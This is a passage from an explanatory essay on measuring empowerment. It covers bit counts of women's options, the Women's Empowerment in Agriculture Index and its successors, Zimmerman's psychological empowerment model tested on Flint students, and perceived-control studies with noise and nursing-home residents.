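| She chooses, but he beats her for three of the four uses | 2 bits |
| She chooses one of eight saris | 3 bits |
| She decides whether to marry | 1 bit |

Punishment can even raise the score. Suppose a woman can use her loan in two ways that bring in the same amount of money. If the observer counts only money as a result, her choice between them scores 0 bits. If her husband beats her for one of them and the observer counts the beating too, the two results become distinguishable and the score rises to 1 bit.

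The last two rows of the table concern Kabeer's distinction between everyday and strategic choices. Few people would say that a woman who can pick any of eight saris but can't refuse a marriage has more empowerment than a woman who can refuse the marriage but owns one sari, yet the information-theoretic measure ranks the first woman higher.

Extending the calculation beyond one step accounts for violence only to the extent that the violence takes away later options. Suppose the woman borrows again the following year, with the same four possible uses, and the final state records how the family used both loans. If she chooses freely each time, she can reach 16 results, or 4 bits. If her husband punishes her for any of the three forbidden uses by taking over the second loan and putting it into the rickshaw, the permitted use still leads to four results, but each forbidden use leads to only one.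 She can then reach only seven results, or 2.81 bits. If he instead beats her and then lets her choose again, she can still reach all 16 results, and the score stays at 4 bits.

It helps with marriage in a similar way. Suppose an observer can distinguish 16 lives that a woman might lead if she refuses a marriage, and four others that she might lead if she accepts. She can reach 20 lives (4.32 bits) if the decision is hers, but only four (2 bits) if her parents marry her off. Choosing which sari to wear on the day of the decision adds no bits, because it makes no difference to her later life.

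But this works because the marriage closes off other lives, and a strategic choice doesn't have to do that. If she is choosing between two husbands, and life with either would offer the same number of options, being able to choose gives her only 1 bit, even if she loves one man and fears the other. Small choices can also add up if their effects last. A woman who buys one sari a year from eight patterns, and keeps them all, can own any of 19,448 collections after ten years. That is 14.25 bits, far more than she gets from deciding whether to marry. The observer could leave saris out of the description of the world, but only by first deciding that they matter less than marriage.

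A longer horizon also doesn't help with options that a woman doesn't recognize. If Vasanti could always have physically left her husband, her capacity already included leaving during the years when she saw abuse as part of a woman's lot, and changing her mind didn't increase it. Effective empowerment doesn't help either, because a woman who predictably stays at home gets 0 bits for that choice whether she values seclusion, fears a beating or has never imagined going out.

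## The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index: measuring agency by survey

A woman may tell an interviewer why she stays at home, which a count of her options can't show. Since the mid-2000s, development researchers have tried to turn such answers into numbers that governments can compare between places and years. The best-known result is the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) helped to develop and which was launched in 2012. According to IFPRI's *Women's Empowerment Measurement Tools Reference Guide* (2025), 280 organizations in 69 countries have used the original version.

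### Why researchers wanted direct measures

Researchers long measured women's power by factors that might produce it. The United Nations tracked its goal of empowering women with the ratio of girls to boys in school, women's share of paid jobs outside farming, and their share of seats in parliament. Other studies used the age gap between husband and wife. But a study that uses schooling as its measure of empowerment cannot test whether schooling empowers women.

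The World Bank needed to know whether its projects empowered people. *Measuring empowerment in practice* (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005) distinguishes three degrees of empowerment, which are the existence, use and achievement of choice. Suppose a village court accepts cases from women. The choice exists for every woman there, a woman uses it if she brings a case, and she achieves it if she gets a ruling. Of the three degrees, channel capacity comes closest to measuring the first, the existence of choice.

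In *Agency and Empowerment*, Ibrahim and Alkire (2007) proposed a short list of indicators that researchers could compare across countries. They based it on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of agency, the ability to pursue goals that one values and has reason to value. The list covered control over personal decisions, autonomy in particular areas of life, household decisions, and the ability to change things in one's own life or community. Where possible, they chose questions that earlier surveys had already used. Few official poverty measures went on to include such indicators. More than a decade later, MPPN, a network of officials and researchers who work on poverty measurement, reviewed 42 multidimensional poverty indices and found that only six had indicators even somewhat related to agency.

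### Scoring one woman

The United States government commissioned the agriculture index for Feed the Future, its program against hunger, and the government's aid agency chose five domains that matched the program's priorities. In *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2013) describe how they turned these domains into ten indicators and tested them in parts of Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda in late 2011. Interviewers questioned one woman and one man in each household, usually a married couple.

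Each domain carries a fifth of the total weight, which its indicators share equally. On each indicator a person is either adequate or inadequate. Here is the calculation for Amina, an invented farmer in Bangladesh:

| Domain and indicator | Weight | Amina's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production: input in decisions | 1/10 | Has some say over the rice and the hens | Adequate |
| Production: autonomy | 1/10 | Keeps hens mainly because she thinks it right | Adequate |
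| Resources: ownership | 1/15 | Owns a cell phone | Adequate |
| Resources: buying and selling | 1/15 | May sell the hens | Adequate |
| Resources: credit | 1/15 | Her husband decided to borrow and how to use the loan | Inadequate |
| Income: control over its use | 1/5 | Decides only on minor household purchases | Inadequate |
| Leadership: group membership | 1/10 | Belongs to a borrowers' group | Adequate |
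| Leadership: speaking in public | 1/10 | Can do it, with a great deal of difficulty | Adequate |
| Time: workload | 1/10 | Works 9 hours, and minds a child during 4 of them | Inadequate |
| Time: leisure | 1/10 | Rates her satisfaction 5 out of 10 | Adequate |

The workload indicator counts secondary tasks at half their length, so Amina's workload comes to 11 hours, above the 10.5-hour limit. The indicators on which she is adequate have a combined weight of 63.3%, and she would need 80% to count as empowered.

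If her husband gave her some say over the money from the hens, she would gain 20 points and reach 83.3%. The main figure would then no longer reflect her long day or his control of the loan, because the calculation ignores the remaining shortfalls of anyone who has reached 80%.

Several of the thresholds are low. A cell phone is enough for adequate ownership, although only 19 people in the pilots owned a phone and no other major asset. Alkire and colleagues set some thresholds by looking at the results. They chose the 80% threshold partly to leave reasonable room for improvement in later surveys, and they left out group leadership because very few people would have passed.

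Alkire and colleagues also tried asking people whether they could change things in their community, a question similar to one on Ibrahim and Alkire's list. In Bangladesh 63% of women passed, compared with 20% of men, while in the other two countries more men than women passed. They thought the answers inconsistent and dropped the question. It may well have been a bad question, but researchers who drop questions with surprising answers are more likely to end up with an index that confirms what they already believed.

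A more attractive feature of the production indicator is that a person can pass either by having some input into decisions or by feeling able to make them if he or she wanted to. A husband who leaves the accounts to his wife because they bore him therefore doesn't count as powerless. The first test records what people do, while the second, like channel capacity, concerns what they could do, though it relies on their own beliefs about that.

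The index barely measures strategic life choices. Alkire and colleagues cite Kabeer's definition of empowerment, but most of their questions are about crops, animals, loans and spending, so Amina could score 83.3% even if she had been married against her will.

### From individual scores to the index

The main component of the index is the five domains score, or 5DE:

5DE = 1 − H × A

H is the share of women who are disempowered, and A is their average inadequacy, the weighted share of indicators on which they fall short. In the Bangladesh pilot, H was 61.0% and A was 41.6%, so the score was 1 − (0.610 × 0.416), or 0.746. The score rises if more women reach the 80% threshold or if women below it fall short on fewer indicators.

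The other component is the Gender Parity Index, or GPI, which compares the woman and the man in each household:

GPI = 1 − H_G × I

H_G is the share of households without parity, and I is the average gap in those households. A household lacks parity if the woman is disempowered and has a higher inadequacy score than the man. Before comparing scores, the calculation raises any below 20% to 20%, so that differences between empowered people don't affect the result. The gap is (w − m) / (1 − m), where w is the woman's score and m is the man's.

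Amina's inadequacy score is 36.7%. If her husband falls short only on leisure, his score is 10%, which is raised to 20%, the cutoff for disempowerment. The gap between them is the difference in their scores (0.167) divided by one minus his adjusted score (0.8), or 20.8%.

The full index is 0.9 × 5DE + 0.1 × GPI. Alkire and colleagues acknowledge that this division is somewhat arbitrary. The pilots gave these results:

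| | Bangladesh | Guatemala | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women empowered | 39.0% | 28.7% | 43.3% |
| Men empowered | 40.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| 5DE (women) | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.789 |
| GPI | 0.899 | 0.813 | 0.898 |
| Full index | 0.762 | 0.702 | 0.800 |

The samples were small and did not represent whole countries, and in Guatemala about a third of the women's data were unusable. Still, the Bangladesh figures show how a single total can mislead. Women and men were almost equally likely to be empowered, but they lacked different things. Control over income accounted for about 20% of the women's disempowerment and less than 3% of the men's, while weak leadership in the community accounted for 44% of the men's. Under the weights, a man who belongs to no group and won't speak in public loses 20 points, the same number as a woman with no control over money, though few women in her position would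 think the two losses equal.

Anyone with the data can at least break the index down into its indicators. The number of women who lack control over income, for example, is probably more useful to know than a district's overall score of 0.76.

### Asking people why they act

The autonomy indicator differs from the other nine because it concerns a person's reasons for acting. It comes from self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. In this theory, a person can be autonomous while depending on other people. For example, a woman who follows her mother's advice acts autonomously if she agrees with it. Someone who lives alone may still lack autonomy if she does everything out of fear of gossip.

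The theory separates reasons for acting by how far a person has made them her own. Under *external regulation*, she acts to get a reward or avoid a punishment. Under *introjected regulation*, she pressures herself through guilt, shame or pride. Under *identified regulation*, she acts because she accepts the value of what she is doing.

The survey has one statement for each. The respondent rates how true it is that she would get in trouble with someone if she acted differently, that she acts so that others won't think poorly of her, and that she personally thinks it is the right thing to do. Each rating runs from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true). The Relative Autonomy Index combines them:

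RAI = 3 × own values − others' opinion − 2 × trouble

The score lies between −9 and 9. Respondents answer for five areas of farming, such as which crops to grow, and pass if they score above 1 in any one area.

Suppose two women could each grow rice or vegetables on their plots, and both grow rice every year. The first thinks rice is the right crop and gives no weight to anything else, so her score is 12 − 1 − 2, or 9. The second sees little point in rice but worries about what her neighbors would think if she stopped growing it, though in fact they wouldn't care. She rates own values 2, others' opinion 4 and trouble 1, for a score of 6 − 4 − 2, or 0. Both women can choose between the same two crops, so each has a channel capacity of 1 bit. Both always choose rice, so each has an effective empowerment of 0 bits. No calculation from their options and actions could tell them apart, because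 they differ only in their reasons.

A woman can also score high on autonomy when she has no choice. If a third woman's land will support only rice and she is happy to grow it, she scores 9 on the Relative Autonomy Index and 0 bits on the choice of crop. So autonomy in this sense can't replace a count of options. It also has the problem that troubled Kabeer and Nussbaum, since a woman who has come to believe that she should obey her husband will report that she acts on her own values.

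The scoring gives 0 both to a woman who rates all three statements "always true" and to one who rates them all "never true", though the first feels strong conflicting pressures and the second may not care at all. The middle statement, which is meant to measure introjection, is about other people's opinions, but Ryan and Deci define introjection as something that happens inside the person.

The pilots gave mixed evidence on whether the questions work. If they do, people who fear trouble should also tend to worry about others' opinions, and people who act more on their own values should tend to do both less. Alkire and colleagues found all of these patterns in Bangladesh. In Uganda, people who feared trouble were not less likely to act on their own values. In Guatemala, all three answers were positively correlated. Respondents there may have agreed with whatever the interviewer read out, although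 a woman can also fear her husband and agree with him. The researchers advised caution with the data from Guatemala and Uganda.

The autonomy score was missing for 17% of the sample in Bangladesh and 24% in Guatemala. The researchers counted people without a score as adequate in autonomy if they did no farming, so some women passed without giving any information about the reasons for their decisions.

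Other evidence supports the autonomy questions. The pilot included similar ones about other parts of life, such as health care, religion and family planning. In Guatemala, women who counted as empowered scored 29.7% higher than other women on autonomy in these areas, but only 6.0% higher on decision-making. The difference was smaller in Uganda and unclear in Bangladesh. Part of it could arise because the index already includes autonomy in farming, but the results suggest that asking for reasons provides information beyond who makes the decisions.

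A later, abbreviated version of the index, which IFPRI's *Pro-WEAI Guide* (2023) dates to 2015, shortened the interview, changed questions that had proved difficult in the field, and left out autonomy. The version for individual projects brought autonomy back for decisions about income, with short stories in place of the three statements. The interviewer describes an imaginary person who spends her income in a certain way for a certain reason, then asks whether the respondent is like her.

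### Newer versions

The project version, known as pro-WEAI, came out in 2018 to help evaluators measure change over the course of a project. It has 12 equally weighted indicators, and a person needs to be adequate on nine. ANSIRH, a research group on reproductive health at the University of California, San Francisco, summarizes the new arrangement, which sorts the indicators into kinds of agency that correspond to power within, power to and power with:

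| Kind of agency | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic (power within) | Autonomy in income, self-efficacy, attitudes to domestic violence, respect within the household |
| Instrumental (power to) | Productive decisions, assets, financial services, control over income, workload, visiting important places |
| Collective (power with) | Membership in groups, membership in influential groups |

Separating the kinds of agency is useful because a project can easily change one without changing the others. If a charity gives a woman a cow, she may gain some control over income but still believe her husband is entitled to beat her. An evaluator who used only the 2012 index would have no indicator of that belief.

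In cognitive interviews, researchers ask respondents how they understood a question and arrived at an answer. *Cognitive interviewing to improve women's empowerment questions in surveys* used this method to test the project version's new questions on health and nutrition and on household relationships. The study found shortcomings in both sets and warned that researchers routinely use such surveys without fully testing them.

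The newest version is the Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS), launched in February 2024. IFPRI's *Scaling up the new Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)* (2024) explains that a tool limited to farming can't track women's empowerment as economies change. *Applying the Women's Empowerment Metric in National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)*, by Myers, Heckert and colleagues, describes a 15-minute set of questions for adults aged 18 to 64 that a statistical office can add to an existing survey. WEMNS keeps the three kinds of agency and adds a domain for resources, such as property rights, phones and financial services. Each domain has three indicators, and all 12 have equal weight.

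The WEMNS indicators of intrinsic agency measure a woman's opinions about women in general, for example whether every woman should be free to choose when to marry. They no longer measure her reasons for what she does. A woman whose parents forced her into marriage may strongly agree that women should have this freedom, perhaps because of what happened to her. The secluded women in Orissa might disagree, although they valued their own way of life.

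By 2025 Liberia, Sierra Leone and Tanzania had added WEMNS to national surveys. All three used agricultural surveys, so the first national results come mainly from people the older index already covered. The *Annual Agricultural Sample Survey* (2026) from Tanzania's National Bureau of Statistics is among the first national reports. According to Myers and colleagues, nobody had yet used WEMNS to evaluate a program's effect.

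In the most demanding test so far, published in May 2026 as *Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)*, Yount, Quisumbing and colleagues analyzed face-to-face interviews with about 4,800 women and men in Bangladesh, Malawi and Nepal. They divided 75 questions into 13 sets, each meant to measure one aspect of empowerment. In nine sets, answers to the different questions were related in a similar way for women and men, and in nine they were related in a similar way across countries.

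Scores can be compared between groups only if people with the same underlying degree of agency tend to give the same answers, whether they are Nepali or Malawian, male or female. Otherwise, a gap between two countries could come from differences in how people use phrases like "some influence". Only one set of questions, on attitudes to sexual harassment, met this standard between women and men, and none met it across countries. Yount and colleagues conclude that the questions need refinement before anyone relies on them for such comparisons, which were a major reason for having a common metric.

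The 13 aspects were also only weakly related to one another. A woman's control over income, for instance, was almost unrelated to her belief in women's freedom to choose their work. These weak relationships give little reason to think that a person's total score on the WEMNS index measures one underlying thing called empowerment. They do not invalidate the index itself, which only counts the indicators on which a person passes and which Yount and colleagues did not test.

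### Who decides?

All these surveys rely heavily on asking who makes decisions, and husbands and wives often give different answers. In *He Says, She Says* (2021), Ambler, Doss and colleagues compared the answers of couples in Bangladesh. Wives more often reported deciding or owning things jointly, while husbands more often reported doing so alone. Women tended to be better off where both spouses said the wife took part, and also where only the wife said so, though often by less. The disagreements therefore seem to contain information about the marriage that a researcher who interviews only one spouse will miss.

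It is also unclear whether deciding alone is better than deciding together. Alkire and colleagues count them equally, citing research in Uganda suggesting that a woman may be better off as joint owner of land than as sole owner of something minor. But "joint" covers very different arrangements. One Guatemalan man told the researchers that he made the decisions but consulted his wife, which he could have described to an interviewer as either a sole or a joint decision. In *Context and Measurement* (2018), Seymour and Peterman used the Relative Autonomy Index to compare sole and joint decisions in Bangladesh and Ghana, and found that the results varied with the decision and the setting.

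The wording and design of a survey can also affect its results. *Do Estimates of Women's Control over Income and Decisionmaking Vary Across Nationally Representative Survey Programs?* recommends comparing results only within the same survey program, because a rise from one program's survey to another's might reflect only a change in the question.

Jayachandran, Biradavolu and Cooper looked for the survey questions that best measure women's agency. For *Using Machine Learning and Qualitative Interviews to Design a Five-Question Survey Module for Women's Agency* (2023), they held long, open interviews with 209 married women in the Indian state of Haryana and scored each woman's agency from what she said. The women also answered a large set of standard survey questions, and an algorithm picked the five that together best predicted the interview scores. An index of these five matched the interview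 scores as closely as an index of all the questions did.

This is good evidence that a short survey can do about as well as a long one. It can't show that the interview scores were right, since they depend on what the researchers counted as agency. The best five questions may also differ outside Haryana.

Another approach is to observe women's choices when money is at stake. In *Measuring and Changing Control* (2018), Almås, Armand and colleagues offered women in poor households in Macedonia a choice between a payment to themselves and a larger one to their husbands. The amount a woman gave up to receive the money herself measured how much she valued controlling it. A government program there had randomly assigned municipalities to have cash offered either to mothers or to household heads. Women gave up less where the program offered the money to mothers, and the researchers interpreted this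 as a gain in empowerment.

This method avoids ambiguous words like "joint", but the amount a woman will give up is hard to interpret. She may refuse to give up anything because her husband would share the money with her, or because he would take it from her if she received it. Jayachandran and colleagues tried a similar choice in Haryana and concluded that it did not classify women's agency correctly there.

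## School students in Flint: the three components of psychological empowerment

The agricultural surveys record who makes a decision, but not whether anyone else knows how to influence that person. Marc Zimmerman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, included that knowledge in his 1995 model of psychological empowerment. Most researchers have measured only a person's feeling of control. Eisman, Zimmerman and colleagues (2016), in *Psychological Empowerment Among Urban Youth*, tested the whole model on 367 school students in and around Flint, Michigan.

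### Belief, understanding and action

Zimmerman's model has three components. The *intrapersonal* component is a person's belief that she can influence what happens around her. The *interactional* component is her understanding of her surroundings, including who holds power and which resources she needs to reach a goal. The *behavioral* component is what she does to gain influence, such as volunteering or organizing her neighbors.

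*Taking Aim on Empowerment Research* (Zimmerman, 1990) shows why understanding matters with the example of residents who want to stop toxic dumping. A petition signed by registered voters may persuade an elected official, but an industry executive doesn't need their votes and may care more about a protest march in his neighborhood. A confident and energetic resident who doesn't know this could spend months collecting signatures that the executive will ignore.

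The Flint survey used three short scales for each component:

| Component | Scales | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrapersonal | Confidence as a leader, confidence in improving the community, self-esteem | Whether the student feels able to make the community better by helping others |
| Interactional | Support from a mentor, adults who could help with local problems, finding resources | "I know what things are needed to do a community project" |
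| Behavioral | Leading others, taking part at school, taking part in the neighborhood | How often the student organizes people to get things done |

Zimmerman didn't think that one questionnaire could measure all this in everyone. His examples of gaining control include living outside an institution, coping with a divorce and persuading a city council. Each takes different knowledge and actions, and someone who is good at one may be helpless at another. He also thought that empowerment varied in degree and over time, so he rejected any threshold above which a person counts as empowered, such as the 80% that the agriculture index later adopted.

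He thinks even a workable universal measure might do harm, because researchers who gave everyone the same test of competence might start to treat empowerment as a personality trait and overlook the organizations and politics around a person. Eisman and colleagues repeat his warning and recommend their own survey mainly for students of a similar age from working-class families. The trouble Yount and colleagues had comparing answers across countries suggests that he had a point. But researchers can't tell whether one group is more empowered than another if each group gets its own questionnaire.

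### Participation and perceived control

Zimmerman began with perceived control, a person's belief that their actions can affect what happens. For his dissertation, *Citizen Participation, Perceived Control, and Psychological Empowerment* (1986), he carried out three studies, which Zimmerman and Rappaport (1988) published as an article under the same title. All three used the same eleven measures of personality, motivation and beliefs about control.

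In the first study, held in a laboratory, Zimmerman sorted people by whether they said they would take part in situations that mattered to them personally, situations that mattered to their community, both or neither. In the second, he sorted people by their actual involvement in community organizations and activities, and in the third he repeated this with a different population.

People who participated more scored higher on the eleven measures. The laboratory results were similar but weaker, so stated willingness to participate is probably a poorer guide than actual participation. A single combination of the measures distinguished the more active groups from the less active. People who scored high on it also tended to score higher on leadership and lower on alienation. Zimmerman interpreted this combination as psychological empowerment and concluded that empowerment combines beliefs with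 actions that make a person part of a community.

In 1992 he and three colleagues found a similar link in a large random sample from Detroit and its suburbs. Different measures of perceived control again formed one dimension, and people who took part in community organizations scored higher on it. The link appeared stronger among African American residents than white residents, which is another reason to be cautious about applying one measure to everyone.

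These results don't show that taking part makes people feel more powerful, since confident people may join more organizations. *Toward Relational Empowerment* (Christens, 2011) cites later research that followed people over time and found that their confidence tended to develop as they took part in community life.

Even then, their confidence may be a poor measure of how much power they have. Zimmerman discusses another study over time, by Chavis and Wandersman, in which members of neighborhood associations could gain a sense of control without seeing any increase in their group's power. He concluded that an organization can empower its members psychologically while having little influence of its own.

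According to Christens, nobody had validated Zimmerman's three components together by 2011. Most researchers had measured only the intrapersonal one, often with a "sociopolitical control scale" made up of statements about the respondent's leadership and influence on policy. Some of the statements hardly concern control. One is about whether the respondent finds it important to participate in local issues, and people can agree with it without expecting to change anything.

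### The Flint survey

Flint lost more than 70,000 jobs in the car industry and nearly half its population over four decades. The students came from six middle schools in the city and the surrounding county, though only 14% attended Flint's own schools. They were 11 to 16 years old, with an average age just under 13, and 60% were girls. At each school, between 61% and 75% of students received free or reduced-price lunches.

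All the students had signed up for after-school activities. The researchers later assigned them at random to a program called Youth Empowerment Solutions or to the usual activities. The 2016 paper uses only the survey taken before this assignment, so it can't show whether the program empowered anyone.

Eisman and colleagues used factor analysis, which assumes that answers to different questions are correlated because they reflect some underlying quality, or factor. The researcher proposes a set of factors and checks how closely they reproduce the correlations in the data. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit, and the RMSEA, which is 0. A lower chi-squared value also means a better fit to the same data.

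| Model | Chi-squared | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor behind all nine scales | 47.49 | 0.97 | 0.050 |
| Three factors, one for each component | 32.68 | 0.99 | 0.036 |
| Three components, with outcomes and background characteristics added | 142.09 | 0.90 | 0.062 |

A three-factor model fit the data significantly better than a one-factor model, and the researchers conclude that the components are distinct. But the one-factor model also fit well, and the correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, so any two of them shared roughly 70% to 85% of their variation. A student who scored high on belief usually scored high on understanding and action too.

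The researchers then added a general factor, psychological empowerment, underlying the three components. The fit did not change, because with three components the two models are statistically equivalent. We therefore can't tell from the fit whether the students had a general quality of empowerment or three qualities that tend to go together. Some students may also agree with statements more readily than others, which would raise the correlations between most of the scales.

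Belief and action are especially hard to separate in a survey like this. The scale for confidence as a leader asks students whether they agree with statements about leading groups, organizing people and getting others to follow their ideas, and the scale for leadership behavior asks how often they do these things. The researchers had to add a direct link between the two scales to improve the model's fit.

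The interactional scales have a different weakness, because they rely on students' own impressions of what they know. A student who agrees that she knows what a community project needs could get full marks and still be wrong about who would have to approve it. The scales also give a lot of space to support from adults, but a student can have a kind mentor without knowing who makes decisions in Flint.

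Students with higher overall empowerment scores reported much more helpful behavior. The standardized coefficient was 0.61, so a student one standard deviation higher on empowerment would average 0.61 standard deviations higher on helpfulness. Part of this correlation probably arises because both measures include helping. The empowerment scales for taking part at school and in the neighborhood include helping people in need, and the helpfulness measure includes often offering to help others.

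The researchers had also expected empowered students to be less aggressive, but the coefficient was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper's abstract contradicts itself on this point. The question remains open, because *The role of empowerment in youth development* indirectly linked young people's perceived sociopolitical control to less violence and substance use. All the Flint answers were self-reports, and the researchers couldn't compare them with school discipline records.

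The students' average scores may be more informative than the fit. On five-point scales, they averaged 4.15 for confidence that they could improve their community but only 3.26 for taking part in it. Many seem to have believed they could change things without having done much to test that belief.

Other researchers still study the intrapersonal component separately. *Measuring Intrapersonal Psychological Empowerment and Ethnic Identity* reports answers from 377 Black girls aged 14 to 17 to an eight-question version of the sociopolitical control scale. The answers fell into the two groups that the scale's designers intended. This supports using the scale with these girls, but it does not show whether they understood local politics or had any influence over it.

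### Riger's criticism

Riger (1993), in *What's wrong with empowerment*, objected that psychologists were studying the feeling of power instead of power itself. People can feel more in control while others still decide their rents, their wages and the quality of their schools. Psychologists who count the feeling as empowerment may help preserve the conditions that made people powerless.

The Flint survey is open to this objection because none of its questions were about whether the students had ever changed anything. A student might believe that she knows four ways to influence the city council when the council ignores all four. She could score high on belief and on action, yet have 0 bits of influence over the council. Her belief may still do her some good, as laboratory experiments with noise suggest.

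Riger also objected to the kind of power psychologists had in mind. Christens describes her as challenging a preference for the traditionally masculine values of mastery and independence over the traditionally feminine values of connection and community. A woman who looks after her mother and shares money with her sisters may have little independence and still be in a strong position, because several people would help her if she lost her job. A questionnaire about personal mastery would probably not measure this kind of strength.

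Both objections still apply. *Beyond the Individual* (Fernández Carrasco, Carrillo Bestagno and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of programs for adolescents, including only studies with some results beyond the psychological level. Even in these studies, most researchers prioritized psychological outcomes. They treated groups and communities mainly as settings for individual change and rarely asked whether the groups themselves had gained power. The reviewers mention that individual change is easier to measure and that funders often prefer it. However, they deliberately left terms such as "collective action" and "youth organizing" out of their search, so they may have missed research on actual influence that doesn't use the word "empowerment".

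In his introduction to *The Cambridge Handbook of Community Empowerment*, a more recent collection, Christens also lists individualism among the problems with how people use the word "empowerment". Perkins shares Riger's first objection and prefers to treat empowerment as part of how people develop and use political leadership, rather than as something they get from taking part.

### Context, relationships and goals

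Zimmerman had already answered part of this criticism in 1990, when he distinguished psychological empowerment from what he called individually oriented conceptions, which ignore a person's circumstances. He wanted researchers to study how a person's thoughts interact with her surroundings, and he recommended interviews and long observation as well as questionnaires.

But he also wrote that an empowered person may have no real political power, as long as she understands her choices. For example, she may know that she can fight now or retreat, and organize or wait. This knowledge is useful, since a tenant who waits until her neighbors are ready to join her may do much better than one who confronts the landlord alone. Still, if the landlord goes on deciding everything, Riger seems right that we shouldn't call the tenant empowered. If we did, a program could count as a success without changing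 her position at all.

Christens proposed adding a fourth, *relational* component, on the grounds that people build and use political power mainly through their relationships. It has five elements:

- working as part of a group, which he calls collaborative competence
- building trust with people of a different class, race, religion or age
- helping others to become empowered
- drawing people into a campaign through personal ties
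- passing on what one has built to those who come later

His example of the last element comes from a study of gay-straight alliances in American high schools, where student leaders tried to make sure their groups would survive after they graduated. He also cites a comparison of two similar community organizing efforts, in which participants had higher psychological empowerment in the one that emphasized relationships than in the one that emphasized local issues. Helping others to become empowered is the most doubtful element, because it isn't clear that someone with much more power can give it to someone with less.

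This is a good answer to the charge of individualism, at least in theory. It is a weaker answer to the charge that psychologists measure feelings, since they could use a questionnaire to ask people how well they cooperate and learn no more about their influence than before. Christens's suggestion that psychologists study social networks is more promising, because they would then examine the actual ties between people. But such studies can also show how power and community conflict. He mentions research by the sociologist Ronald Burt, in which some people gain power because they are the only link between groups. A person in that position might lose power by introducing the groups to each other.

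In 2010, the American psychologists Lauren Cattaneo and Aliya Chapman instead described empowerment as a repeated process in which someone who lacks power chooses a personally meaningful goal that would increase her power, acts on it, and considers what effect she had. Her confidence, knowledge and skills change along the way and influence what she tries next.

Cattaneo and Chapman's model makes an important addition by including the effect of a person's actions. If a resident petitions the council for a year without result, Zimmerman's behavioral component may still count a year of participation. In Cattaneo and Chapman's model, she would have to ask why the petition failed and whether to try something else. She can still misjudge what she achieved, so the model doesn't remove the gap between perceived and actual influence, but it does consider results. The model also depends on what she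 wants, which the formal measure of empowerment deliberately leaves out.

### Options a resident doesn't know about

A person can also have more influence than she realizes. Suppose a resident could speak at a public meeting, collect signatures, visit her council member or join a neighborhood association that negotiates with the town council, and each of these would reliably lead to a different council decision. Her capacity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, when computed over the four actions available to her. But if she has heard only of the public meetings, her capacity over the actions she knows of is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

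She can also do nothing. If that leads to a fifth result, the two figures become 2.32 bits and 1 bit, so the gap is smaller but still large.

If a neighbor tells her about the other three methods, the second figure rises from 0 to 2 bits while the first stays at 2. Most people would say that the neighbor had helped empower her, and Zimmerman's interactional component explains why. Before the conversation, nothing would have stopped her from visiting her council member, but she had no way of choosing to do it.

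An option is a recognized choice if the person knows of it and regards it as open to her. If the resident has heard of the association but assumes it is not for people like her, it doesn't belong on the shorter list either. By this count, Vasanti's capacity did rise when she began to see leaving her husband as something she could do.

The shorter list still doesn't cover everything in Zimmerman's interactional component. In the campaign against toxic dumping, a petition might persuade only the official and a march only the executive. A newcomer who knows of both methods would then have a capacity of 1 bit over the actions she knows of, the same as an experienced organizer. But the organizer can choose whom to persuade, and the newcomer can't, because she doesn't know which method works on whom. Her capacity is 0 bits if we calculate it from what she expects, since she considers either result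 equally likely whatever she does. The same was true of the person who didn't know how the lamp's wiring was set that morning.

These corrections require information about the person as well as her surroundings. An observer can learn from the council's rules how residents may influence it. But to find out which ways a resident knows of, and what she expects from them, the observer has to ask her or infer it from her behavior, which is much less reliable.

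## Noise experiments and nursing homes: perceived and objective control

People may benefit from believing that they have influence, even if they never use it. The psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer found early evidence of this around 1970, when they exposed volunteers to loud noise and told some of them that they could stop it. Later researchers looked for similar effects in nursing homes, lotteries and experiments on animals.

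### A switch that nobody pressed

Glass and Singer's participants worked on simple tasks while hearing bursts of office machinery and foreign speech at about 108 decibels. The experimenters showed some participants a switch that would end the noise, but said they would prefer that it not be used. Squash Magazine's *Will's World Control* (2011), a popular retelling, reports that almost nobody used it.

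Klein, Faraday and Quigley (2004) explain in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* that participants adapted quickly to the noise but did worse once it had stopped. They tolerated less frustration, gave up sooner and performed poorly on new tasks. Participants who had the switch kept trying for much longer at puzzles they did not know were unsolvable, and they missed fewer errors when proofreading. *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of Uncontrollable Environmental Events*, by Glass, Singer and Pennebaker, mostly covers such effects on performance shortly after the noise, so it provides little information about health.

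The result depended on what else the experimenters told people. Gardner reported in 1978 that the noise did not have its usual aftereffects when participants first signed a consent form saying that they could leave. He proposed that the form itself gave them a sense of control. This supports Glass and Singer's idea, but it makes their experiment hard to repeat under modern ethical rules.

In a 1996 guide to the many concepts of control, the American psychologist Ellen Skinner distinguished perceived control from *objective control*, the effect a person's actions can actually have, and from *experienced control*, what a person feels while trying to bring something about. A participant in the noise experiments who never used the switch had perceived control but no experience of using it, and she had objective control only if the switch worked.

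Skinner also distinguished believing that a method works from believing that one can use it. The resident who has heard of her neighborhood association but thinks it is not for people like her has the first belief but not the second.

### Plants and films in a nursing home

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. They tested this on two floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents how much they could decide for themselves, offered each a plant to choose and look after, and let them pick one of two evenings to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents. Nurses handed out the plants and watered them, and the staff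 decided which evening each resident would see the film.

Three weeks later, combined ratings by nurses and residents had improved for 93% of the fourth-floor group and 21% of the second-floor group. This is a surprisingly large difference for a short speech, a plant and a film. Choosing which of two evenings to see the film amounts to 1 bit, and in Kabeer's terms it is an everyday choice, not a strategic one.

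The researchers randomly assigned the treatments to only two floors, so anything else that changed on one floor, such as a new nurse, could have affected the result. Many residents also gave no answers about their own happiness. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, lists 45 responses and a non-response rate of 51%.

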